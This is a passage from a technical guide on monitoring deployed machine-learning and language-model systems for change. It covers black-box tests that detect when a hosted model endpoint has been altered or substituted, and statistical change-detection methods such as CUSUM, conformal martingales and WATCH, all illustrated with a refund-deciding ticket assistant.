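If the old version grants a refund on a borderline ticket 90% of the time, two of its runs disagree 18% of the time. An engineer who ran the ticket once before an update and once after it would therefore have an 18% chance of seeing churn even if the update did nothing. If the new version grants the refund only 60% of the time, two of its runs disagree 48% of the time, and a run of the old version disagrees with a run of the new one 42% of the time. The average disagreement within a version is 33%, so the excess between versions is 9 percentage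 points. In practice, the engineer runs each probe several times on both versions, counts the disagreements among pairs of runs, and averages the excess over the probe set.

New errors need a similar adjustment. If a refund is the correct decision for this ticket, the update lowered the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 60%, so the ticket counts as 0.3 of a new error.

### Testing a hosted model from outside

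Many companies use a language model that runs on somebody else's servers. They can't compare weights, and often can't get the output probabilities needed to compute KL divergence to the base model. They can still send the same prompts repeatedly and test whether the answers come from the same distribution as before.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares two samples of answers. The user collects one as a reference, either from the same service at an earlier date or from a trusted copy of the model, and the other from the service today. The test calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the samples with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. A permutation test then estimates how likely a value at least as large would be by chance.

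The test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate when it used 25 prompts and ten answers to each, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations were watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text) and quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine companies. It flagged 11 of them as different from the weights Meta had published. An audit of the most expensive endpoint cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts.

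These prices are low for a single audit but add up for continuous monitoring. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced the cost by sending a single letter, "x", and asking for one token along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Their test averages each token's log probability over repeated requests and compares the averages between periods. They tried it on 290 altered versions of five open models, some differing from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. Its AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions. The uncertainty ranges for the log-probability test and the algebra questions overlap, so the test's main advantage over the questions is price. At GPT-4.1 rates, collecting one answer per prompt every hour cost $0.14 a year for the log-probability test and $332 for the algebra questions.

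The same team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nearly all affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a specific change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. The method also requires the provider to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, did so.

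*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score. At a temperature of zero, most prompts always give the same first token, even after a small change in the weights. On a border input, the first token varies between the tied candidates, and a tiny change in the weights can break the tie so that only one appears. To find border inputs, the researchers sent many random prompts three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer.

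The simplest form of the test flags a change when a token appears in one period's answers but not in the other's. This is unreliable for a single prompt with few repeats, because if two tokens are equally likely, three requests will all return the same one 25% of the time. The researchers therefore used five prompts, with three requests each, and averaged the total variation from a reference of 50 answers per prompt. This gave an AUC of 0.90, and running the full test every hour cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61 for a similar cost.

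The team then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, address a related problem, in which a reseller charges for one model and supplies a cheaper one. They ask the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours, because models have different favourites. A chi-squared test compares the choices on each of five prompts with a stored reference, and the Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values:

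T = (1/5) Σ tan(π(½ − pⱼ))

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A single revealing prompt can decide the result. If four of the five p-values are 0.5 and the fifth is 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005.

The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in all 240 combinations of a claimed model and a substitute. For the four claimed models in their cost analysis, audits using 250 requests were correct more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over the genuine model and 15 substitutes. The genuine model makes up only one-sixteenth of that average, so audits could still wrongly flag it as a substitute up to 8% of the time.

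| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250 | Median power 77.4% | $0.14 to $0.93 per audit on the dearest endpoint |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10, one token each | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| Border inputs | Text | 15, one token each | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year for a full test every hour |
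| Choices from a short list | Text | 250 | Over 99.5% correct for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

The rows aren't a ranking, because detecting a different model is much easier than detecting one step of fine-tuning. The costs exclude the initial reference sample. A monitor that tests every hour also needs to correct for repeated testing. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents another method, but it requires the tester to run a copy of the genuine model locally, so it can't be used for models whose weights are private.

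A positive result from any of these tests shows only that the answers differ. Miao and colleagues found that changing the system prompt or another setting could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to resold models, cautions that a negative result doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the model it claims to, since the result covers only the prompts tested. A dishonest reseller could also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

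### Three server faults at Anthropic

Faults that affect only some requests are especially hard to detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it reached 16%.
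- From 25 August, a misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- New code for choosing tokens, released at about the same time, exposed a hidden compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. The bug came and went with unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

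Users began complaining in early August, but the company at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and began releasing fixes on 2 September.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the faults. Its evaluations were noisy and didn't capture the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports didn't point to one cause.

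The low share of faulty requests also makes detection difficult for purely statistical reasons. If a share π of requests goes to a faulty server, the distribution of answers is

P = (1 − π) · P_normal + π · P_faulty

If a fault affects a fraction π of requests, total variation from normal is π times what it would be if every request were faulty, and squared MMD is π² times as large. The number of answers needed to detect the fault grows roughly as 1/π². A tester needs about 40 times as many answers when π is 16% as when every request is faulty, and about 16,000 times as many when π is 0.8%.

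Checking for something that normally never happens is far more efficient. If a fault puts a Thai character in 0.8% of English replies, checking about 375 replies gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message, while others noticed nothing. An outside tester who sent every probe in one session could have seen many faults or none, so probes need to come from many separate sessions.

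Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and that it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

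## Deciding when a change is more than noise

Suppose engineers track 20 signals from the ticket assistant, such as the PSI of the ticket mix and churn on the probe set, and test each one every day at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a quiet day, when nothing has changed, is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A significance level limits the false alarm rate of a single comparison, but a monitor that tests 20 signals every day makes 7,300 comparisons a year. If the signals are independent and each is tested at 5%, the monitor will raise a false alarm on nearly two out of three days when nothing has changed, and staff will probably soon stop taking alarms seriously. Testing each signal at 0.25% lowers the daily chance to about 5%, which still means about 18 days a year with a false alarm.

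### False alarms and delay

There are two common measures of false alarms. The false-alarm probability is the chance that a detector ever sounds if nothing changes. The average run length is the average number of readings until it sounds if nothing changes. Detection delay is how long the detector takes to respond to a real change. Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

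In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out that a detector with a false-alarm probability below 1 has an infinite average run length, because it has some chance of never raising a false alarm. They recommend controlling the false-alarm probability when false alarms are unacceptable, and the average run length when staff can tolerate an occasional one.

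A detector with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. For example, a detector that sounds on the first reading half the time, and otherwise after 2,000 readings, has an average run length of about 1,000.

### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart compares each reading x with the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of a quiet period:

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

The usual version, the three-sigma chart, triggers an alarm when z is above 3 or below −3. If returns average 20% of the assistant's tickets and 200 tickets arrive each day, the standard deviation of the daily share is 2.8 percentage points, so the alarm triggers above 28.5% or below 11.5%. For normally distributed readings, this happens by chance on 0.27% of days, or about once every 370 days (the average run length).

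If returns rise permanently to 22.8%, a shift of one standard deviation, each day's reading still has only a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, so the chart takes an average of 44 days to detect the change. It is slow because it uses only the latest reading.

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) adds up small deviations. It keeps one running total for increases and one for decreases:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

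C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

Both totals start at zero, and the alarm sounds when either exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls the totals back towards zero in quiet periods. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. *To Compare Time-Weighted Graphs to Evaluate the Inclination of the Acetabular Component*, a paper on the angle of hip implants, describes a k of 0.5 with an h of 4 to 5 as the general preference.

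*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies CUSUM, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, to 15 simulated readings whose mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher from the eighth reading on. None of the readings crosses a three-sigma limit.

| Reading | z | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm sounds on reading 12, the fifth after the change. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, estimates the start of a change as the first reading after C⁺ was last zero. Here that gives reading 2, six readings too early, because a few high values before the change kept C⁺ above zero. The estimate is at best a rough guide for engineers looking for the update that caused an alarm.

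The same chapter gives average run lengths for both methods:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.40 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 readings, compared with 44 for the control chart, and gives fewer false alarms. The control chart is faster for large shifts, starting just above 2.5 standard deviations according to a table in JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*. Engineers can run both, though the combination gives more false alarms than either alone.

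Greatly reducing CUSUM's false alarms adds relatively little delay. The table below uses the limits that Bourazas lists for the upward total alone, with k = 0.5. The delays come from an approximation in the same lecture.

| Average run length with no change | Limit h | Average delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.225 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 3.502 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.071 | 10.5 |

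False alarms become 20 times rarer, while the delay only doubles.

For counts of errors, the allowance depends on the two error rates that engineers want to tell apart. If auditors check refund decisions in batches of 100 and want to detect a rise in errors from 1.5% to 4%, Bourazas's formula gives an allowance of 2.55 errors per batch. The total tends to fall while batches average 1.5 errors and to rise once they average 4.

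### Detectors for data streams

CUSUM needs a known mean. The Page–Hinkley test replaces it with the running average x̄ₜ of all readings so far:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + xₜ − x̄ₜ − δ

The alarm for an increase sounds when mₜ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a limit λ. The allowance δ has the same role as k. Comparing readings with their running average is convenient for a new system, but an early change can go undetected because it quickly shifts the average. For example, with δ = 0.5 and λ = 5, suppose the readings jump from 0 to 1. After 100 zeros, the alarm sounds on the 12th reading of 1. After only ten zeros, it never sounds, because the average rises too quickly for mₜ to get even 1.7 above its lowest value.

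The drift detection method (DDM) monitors a classifier's error rate, so it needs correct answers. After i audited decisions with an error rate of pᵢ, the standard error is

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

DDM records p_min and s_min, the values of pᵢ and sᵢ when their sum was lowest. It warns when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2·s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3·s_min. After a warning, the system can start saving new examples to retrain on if drift follows.

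Suppose the assistant gets 1.5% of its first 2,000 audited refund decisions wrong and its error rate then jumps to 4%. Ignoring noise, DDM signals drift after about 550 more audits. If the jump comes after 20,000 decisions, DDM needs about 1,500, because it averages the new errors with many more earlier decisions.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this by discarding old data. It keeps a window of the latest n readings, each between 0 and 1, and splits it into an older and a newer part at many different points. With n₀ readings in the older part and n₁ in the newer, it drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

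ε = √(½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ))

The window grows in stable periods and shrinks after a change. If the mean hasn't changed, the chance of a wrong cut is at most δ at each step, but those chances accumulate over many steps.

The basic formula sets a very high threshold for detecting a change. With δ = 5% and 1,000 audited decisions in each part, ε is 0.11, so ADWIN would miss the jump in refund errors from 1.5% to 4%. Detecting it would take about 24,000 decisions in each part. A common refinement needs far fewer because it uses the variance of the readings, which is small when errors are rare.

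### Evidence that multiplies

Betting-based tests can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The evidence against "no change" starts at 1, like a gambler's capital. Each new reading multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. When the data contradict "no change", the factors tend to exceed 1 and the evidence grows exponentially.

With no change, a result called Ville's inequality gives

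P(evidence ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off on an unchanged stream, because the average evidence across such streams stays at 1. If more than one in 100 of them reached 100, and the test stopped there, those streams alone would bring the average above 1. For 20 signals, engineers can set each alarm at 2,000, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1% even if the signals are related.

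The simplest factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability density of the reading after the suspected change divided by its density before. For a normal reading and an upward shift of one standard deviation, the ratio is

exp(z − 0.5)

Its logarithm, z − 0.5, is what CUSUM adds to C⁺ when k is 0.5. CUSUM is therefore a betting test on a logarithmic scale that restarts whenever the evidence falls below 1, and its limit of 5 corresponds to evidence of e⁵, or about 148. Restarting lets CUSUM detect a change quickly after a long quiet period, but it also creates unlimited opportunities for false alarms, so the lifetime guarantee no longer applies.

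### Conformal test martingales

To compute a likelihood ratio, engineers must know the distribution of readings before and after the change. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) argues that CUSUM and similar methods make very strong assumptions of this kind, and that the form of the change is usually unknown in practice.

Conformal test martingales use ranks instead. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current one, as the evidence's does when nothing has changed.) Engineers choose a score α for each reading, such as the true value minus the model's prediction. The conformal p-value of reading n is its rank among all the scores so far:

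pₙ = (number of scores below αₙ + θ · number of scores equal to αₙ) / n

Here θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and αₙ counts as equal to itself. If the tenth reading has the third-lowest score, its p-value falls between 0.2 and 0.3. If the readings are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

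Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, bet against this even spread with the factor

f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 not to bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the evidence by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Their method divides the starting evidence equally among the three bets and redistributes 1% of it before each reading. The factor never exceeds 1.5, so even the most extreme data need at least 12 readings to raise the evidence from 1 to 100.

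The researchers trained models to predict the quality of white wines, tested them on more white wines, and then switched to red ones. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of model and score. With the alarm threshold at 100, the median delay in detecting the switch was 55 wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees), both scored by the signed prediction error. The delay was 29 wines with a score based only on the distance to the nearest training example, which needs no quality ratings. The slowest combination had a delay of 720. The delay therefore depends heavily on the score, which engineers have to choose before they know what will change.

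In some runs, the evidence stopped growing after the switch to red wines. Conformal p-values rank each reading against everything seen so far, so as red wines accumulate, another red wine no longer looks unusual. A test that misses a change early may therefore never detect it.

Evidence also shrinks during quiet periods because the bets tend to lose. If it has fallen to 0.001 by the time of the change, it has to grow 100,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues address this with conformal versions of CUSUM and a related method, Shiryaev–Roberts. With Sₙ for the evidence after n readings, these compare it with every earlier value:

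CUSUM: max Sₙ / Sᵢ

Shiryaev–Roberts: Σ Sₙ / Sᵢ

Raising an alarm when the statistic reaches c then guarantees an average run length of at least c, but it does not guarantee a low probability of ever raising a false alarm.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recover the stronger guarantee by starting a new bet at every reading. Each bet gets a small share of the starting evidence, and the shares add up to no more than 1. A bet that starts near the change has lost little. They prove that for a change after T readings, the delay of their method grows as

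ln T / KL(new, old)

whereas the delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to T. For a shift of one standard deviation in normal data, KL is 0.5, so the formula gives a delay of about 14 readings after 1,000 quiet ones and 18 after 10,000. These are limiting results, and delays in practice also depend on the alarm level and the betting rule.

In one simulation, the new method was about 350 times faster than the standard one for the latest changes. Part of the gap comes from the betting rule, which cuts the evidence by about two-thirds at a typical quiet reading. Vovk and colleagues' more cautious bets lose far less evidence. The method also assumes that readings are independent, and in a deployed system they often aren't.

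### WATCH

A standard conformal martingale can raise an alarm for a harmless change in inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors don't need a warning if more of the patients are young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, but they do need one if a new microbe makes children much sicker than before.

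WATCH runs two tests in parallel. One monitors only the inputs. When its evidence passes a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate a weight for each old example:

w(x) = new density of x / old density of x

The main test then uses these weights to rank the new prediction error against the old ones, so old examples that resemble the new inputs count for more. It raises an alarm only if the new errors look unusual after this adjustment. The cause can be concept drift, or inputs that have moved too far for the weights to compensate.

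The researchers tested WATCH on a survey of medical spending, with 3,000 new records and a harmless shift after the first 500. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale's evidence passed the alarm level and WATCH's didn't. They also brightened photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, at three levels of severity. The standard method raised an alarm at the mildest level, whereas WATCH did so only at the most severe. These results are averages of just five runs.

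The paper compares average detection delays for harmful changes on three data sets. All three methods in the table are designed to have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The third method tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range.

| Data set | WATCH | Standard conformal martingale | Tracking range errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 475.2 |
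| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 192.4 | 607.7 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 813.1 |

WATCH is no faster than the standard martingale, but it raises fewer unnecessary alarms. Its large lead over error tracking depends on the kind of guarantee. When the researchers controlled average run length instead, WATCH averaged 155.6 readings on the bike data and the best error-tracking method averaged 154.3.

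The guarantee assumes that the weights are exactly right, but WATCH estimates them from data and leaves the effect of approximate weights to future work. The main test also needs correct answers, so slow audits add to its delay.

The first four versions of the paper left out a further assumption. In the fifth, Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with three observations and add a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows each new observation to depend on which values came before, but not on their order. The condition holds in the situation WATCH tests for, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments. It does limit the wider theory for systems whose recent history matters.

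### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The wine experiment involved a sudden change, which is the easiest kind to detect and date. A gradual change has no single starting point that an engineer could recognize at the time. If the average standardized reading rises by 0.05 a day, then, ignoring noise, the CUSUM total with k = 0.5 and h = 5 stays at zero for the first ten days because the shift is no larger than the allowance k. The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 24, when the mean has moved by 1.2 standard deviations.

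A detector that discards its old reference after each alarm will sound again every time a change recurs, such as the rush of returns after Christmas. Engineers can save a reference for each past pattern and, after an alarm, check whether the new readings match a saved one. If they do, an earlier version of the model may already suit the conditions.

### Regimes and outliers

A single extreme reading could be an outlier or the first day of a new regime. Bayesian online change-point detection assigns probabilities to both explanations and updates them as readings arrive. It tracks the run length r, here meaning the number of readings since the last change. With H for the chance of a change at any reading, each possible run either continues or ends:

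P(run continues) ∝ P(r) · P(new reading | last r readings) · (1 − H)

P(new run starts) ∝ Σ P(r) · P(new reading | no earlier readings) · H

The sum covers all possible run lengths, and the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose readings have long averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, H is 1%, and the prior for the mean of a new regime is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A reading of 4 is so unlikely under the old regime that it raises the probability of a change from 1% to 81%. The probability that a new regime began with the 4 then falls to 13% if the next reading is 0.2, or rises to 99.7% if it is 3.8.

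The 81% is too high if occasional stray readings are normal. If the model allows 1% of readings to be strays with a much wider spread, the first reading of 4 gives only a 45% chance of a new regime. A second high reading still raises that chance above 99%, because a new regime makes more high readings likely and an outlier doesn't.

Hidden Markov models suit regimes that return. They assume a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own distribution of readings and its own chance of passing to another state. The probability of being in state j after reading xₜ is

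P(j) ∝ P(xₜ | j) · Σ P(i yesterday) · P(i → j)

where the sum runs over all states i. Suppose the assistant's return tickets have a normal state with mean 0 and a holiday state with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each state has a 98% chance of continuing to the next day, so it lasts 50 days on average. Starting from the normal state, three daily readings of 2 raise the probability of the holiday state to 8%, 33% and 70%. A three-sigma chart would ignore all three readings.

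The result depends on the assumed 98%. If states tended to last only five days, the model would switch much sooner and follow more passing fluctuations. A hidden Markov model also has to assign every reading to one of its known states. A postal strike unlike anything in its training data would still be labelled "normal" or "holiday", whereas Bayesian change-point detection can start a new run with an unfamiliar mean.

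### What breaks the guarantees

Readings close together in time are often correlated, which makes false alarms more common. In Bourazas's example, a CUSUM designed for an average run length of 200 has an average run length of 38 when half of each reading's deviation from the mean carries over to the next. Calculating a metric over overlapping windows can also create correlation. If engineers calculate PSI every day from the last seven days of tickets, consecutive readings share six days of data.

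The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. If half of each deviation carries over and yesterday's reading was 2 above the mean, the forecast for today is 1 above it. Using the errors restores the false-alarm rate, but the forecasts also adjust to part of any real change. In this example, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the readings shifts the errors by only about 0.58 standard deviations. That is close to the 0.5 row of the published table, where the average delay is 38 readings, compared with 10 for a shift of one standard deviation.

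A poorly estimated baseline also makes false alarms more frequent. If the estimated mean is off by half a standard deviation, which is typical with only four independent baseline readings, an unchanged system looks permanently shifted, and CUSUM's average run length falls from 465 to 38. With 100 independent readings, the typical error is 0.1 standard deviations, for which JMP gives an average run length of 349.

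Seasonal patterns violate exchangeability. If Mondays always bring more returns, a conformal martingale can grow because the order of the readings does matter, even though nothing unusual has happened. Engineers can subtract the usual weekly pattern first or use a seasonal reference. But if they test Mondays only against other Mondays, they get one reading a week, so a delay of ten readings lasts ten weeks.

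Dependence is harder to remove when the system's own updates cause it. The ticket assistant consults its past decisions, so one wrong refund can lead to several similar ones. Errors then cluster even if customers haven't changed. New cases also replace old ones, so the order of past decisions affects the next one, and a test of those decisions no longer satisfies bag sufficiency.

Updates to the model can also change the scores. After Monday's fine-tuning, the assistant makes different prediction errors on the same kind of ticket, so a conformal test can signal a change even when the tickets haven't changed. Scoring every ticket with a frozen copy of the model avoids this, but the test then detects only changes in the tickets and their correct answers, not in the updated assistant.

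The alternative is to restart the test after each update, with a new set of baseline readings. If each weekly test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 41% when the tests are independent, and it can reach 52% when they aren't. Raising the alarm level from 100 to 5,200 lowers the yearly chance to 1%. But each restart discards the evidence already collected, so a change that takes more than a week of readings to detect may never set off the alarm.

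## What drift signals can and cannot identify

A drift alarm shows that a reading has moved by more than chance would explain, but not what caused the movement or whether the system's answers have got worse. Some harmful changes never set off an alarm.

### Same tickets, different correct answers

Suppose 50% of tickets concern deliveries, 30% billing and 20% returns. The assistant refunds every return, as company policy requires, and makes no errors. The company then bans these refunds without telling customers or engineers. The mix and wording of the tickets stay the same, but every decision on a return is now wrong, so the error rate rises from zero to 20%.

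No input monitor can detect this change. Such a monitor is a rule that takes a batch of tickets and either raises an alarm or doesn't. The batches come from the same distribution before and after Monday, so

P(alarm | new policy) = P(alarm | old policy)

The right-hand side is the false-alarm rate. A monitor that gives false alarms on 5% of days has the same 5% chance of raising an alarm on any day after the change, whichever distance it uses and however many tickets it processes. Recording the assistant's decisions doesn't help either, as the earlier example of the shortened refund period showed. Correct answers do help, because an auditor who works out the right decision for 14 randomly chosen tickets has a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

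### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Engineers use labelled reference cases to find the confidence level below which the share of cases equals the model's error rate. If the model got 10% of these cases wrong and its confidence was below 0.7 on 10% of them, the threshold is 0.7. If 18% of new cases later fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 18%. In tests on image and text data, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

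The same paper proves that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Without restrictions on the classifier, engineers can work out its accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine P(Y | X).

Suppose a model grants a refund whenever a ticket mentions damage. Out of 100 reference tickets, 40 mention damage, and 20 of those deserve a refund. No other ticket does. Later, 70 out of 100 tickets mention damage. Under covariate shift, half of those 70 still deserve a refund. Under label shift, more goods are arriving broken and one in four undeserving customers still mentions damage, so 60 of the 70 deserve a refund.

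| Period and assumption | Tickets that mention damage | Tickets that deserve a refund | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Later, covariate shift | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| Later, label shift | 70 | 60 | 10 |

The new tickets and the model's decisions are identical in the last two rows, yet the error rate has nearly doubled in one and halved in the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with continuous data. ATC would also miss the reversed refund policy, because the assistant is as confident about returns as before.

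Engineers can make a model's probabilities less accurate if they confuse covariate shift with a change in how common a disease is and recalibrate the model on that basis. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues on this confusion.

### Combining the signals

Engineers can narrow down the cause by looking at inputs, state, probe-set outputs and audited errors together. The table gives typical readings for one cause at a time. For changes outside the system, it shows the readings before the next update. These readings apply only if the probe set goes straight to the model rather than through the form customers fill in.

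| Cause | Inputs | State | Outputs on the probe set | Error on checked cases | Can look the same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Changed | Same | Same | Higher, lower or same | Data-collection fault, regime change |
| Concept drift | Same | Same | Same | Usually higher | Regime change |
| Software fault in data collection | Changed | Same | Same | Usually higher | Covariate shift, regime change |
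| Software fault in the servers that run the model | Same | Same | Changed | Usually higher | An update that nobody recorded |
| Normal learning | Same | Changed | Changed | Lower or same | Corrupted feedback |
| Corrupted feedback | Same | Changed | Changed | Higher, but may appear lower | Normal learning |
| Regime change | Changed or same | Same | Same | Higher, lower or same | Covariate shift, concept drift |

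Regime change produces the same drift readings as covariate shift and concept drift because it is a lasting case of one or both. To distinguish a data-collection fault from a real change in customers, engineers can compare the raw tickets with the data that reached the model. For example, if the form has stopped passing on the order date, the raw tickets will still contain it.

Corrupted feedback is harder to recognize. Suppose the staff who correct the assistant's decisions have misread the refund rules, so fine-tuning teaches the assistant their mistake. If the same staff also audit its decisions, measured error falls as true error rises, and every reading looks like successful learning. The remedy is to have someone else do some of the audits.

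Audits can also mislead when the mix of cases changes, as *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) points out. Suppose auditors check 90 simple tickets and 10 complex ones each week because that was once the mix, and the assistant gets 1% of the simple ones and 8% of the complex ones wrong. They report an average error of 1.7%. If complex tickets grow to half of the total, the true error rate is 4.5%, but the auditors still report 1.7%. An input alarm can't measure error, but it can alert the auditors that their sample needs to change.

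### Drift in a system that learns

In a frozen model, a change in the weights means that something has gone wrong. In a learning system it may be exactly what operators want. To find out, engineers can run the old version on new tickets. Let E(v, t) be the error rate of version v on audited tickets from period t. Then

E(new, now) − E(old, before) = [E(new, now) − E(old, now)] + [E(old, now) − E(old, before)]

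The first bracket is the effect of the update, and the second is the effect of the change in tickets and correct answers. Suppose the old version got 1.5% of last month's refund decisions wrong and would get 4% wrong on this month's tickets, while the new version gets 2.5% wrong. The change in tickets and correct answers added 2.5 percentage points of error, and the update removed 1.5. Because state drift and error rose together, someone looking only at those two measures could wrongly blame the update.

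A state that isn't changing is just as ambiguous, because the assistant may have nothing left to learn or its weekly fine-tuning job may be failing. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) use "knowledge staleness" for the growing mismatch between current practice and a model that nobody updates. They also describe the opposite danger, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new cases worsens performance on older kinds that may return.

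The assistant's decisions can also change its future data. Suppose its memory holds ten cases of a borderline complaint, five refunded and five refused. For each new complaint, it copies the decision from one of the ten at random, and the new case then replaces one of the ten, also chosen at random. If nobody corrects it, all ten cases will eventually have the same decision by chance alone, after about 65 tickets on average. That decision is equally likely to be a refund or a refusal. Two copies of the assistant that started with the same memory could therefore end up with opposite rules, even though neither the customers nor the correct answers had changed.

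Feedback loops also involve people outside the system. If the assistant refuses most claims about late parcels, customers may stop making them. The input monitor then reports covariate shift that the assistant itself caused. Comparing the old and new versions also becomes less reliable, because customers would have submitted different tickets to the old version.

A model's predictions can also change the outcomes that later serve as labels. Suppose a hospital model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 patients will deteriorate without treatment. Doctors act on its warnings, and only 20 deteriorate. Judged by these outcomes, the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two, and retraining on them would weaken its warnings about the patients it helped. A company can break such a feedback loop by sending a small random share of tickets to staff who don't see the assistant's decision, but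 a hospital can't as easily withhold warnings about randomly chosen patients.

### Comparisons of detectors

Most comparisons of drift detectors test whether they detect a shift that researchers introduced. Rabanser and colleagues applied noise, rotations, missing classes and other shifts to two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The best method compared the classifier's output probabilities on old and new images. On average, it detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. It detected 14% of small shifts with 100 images and 54% with 10,000.

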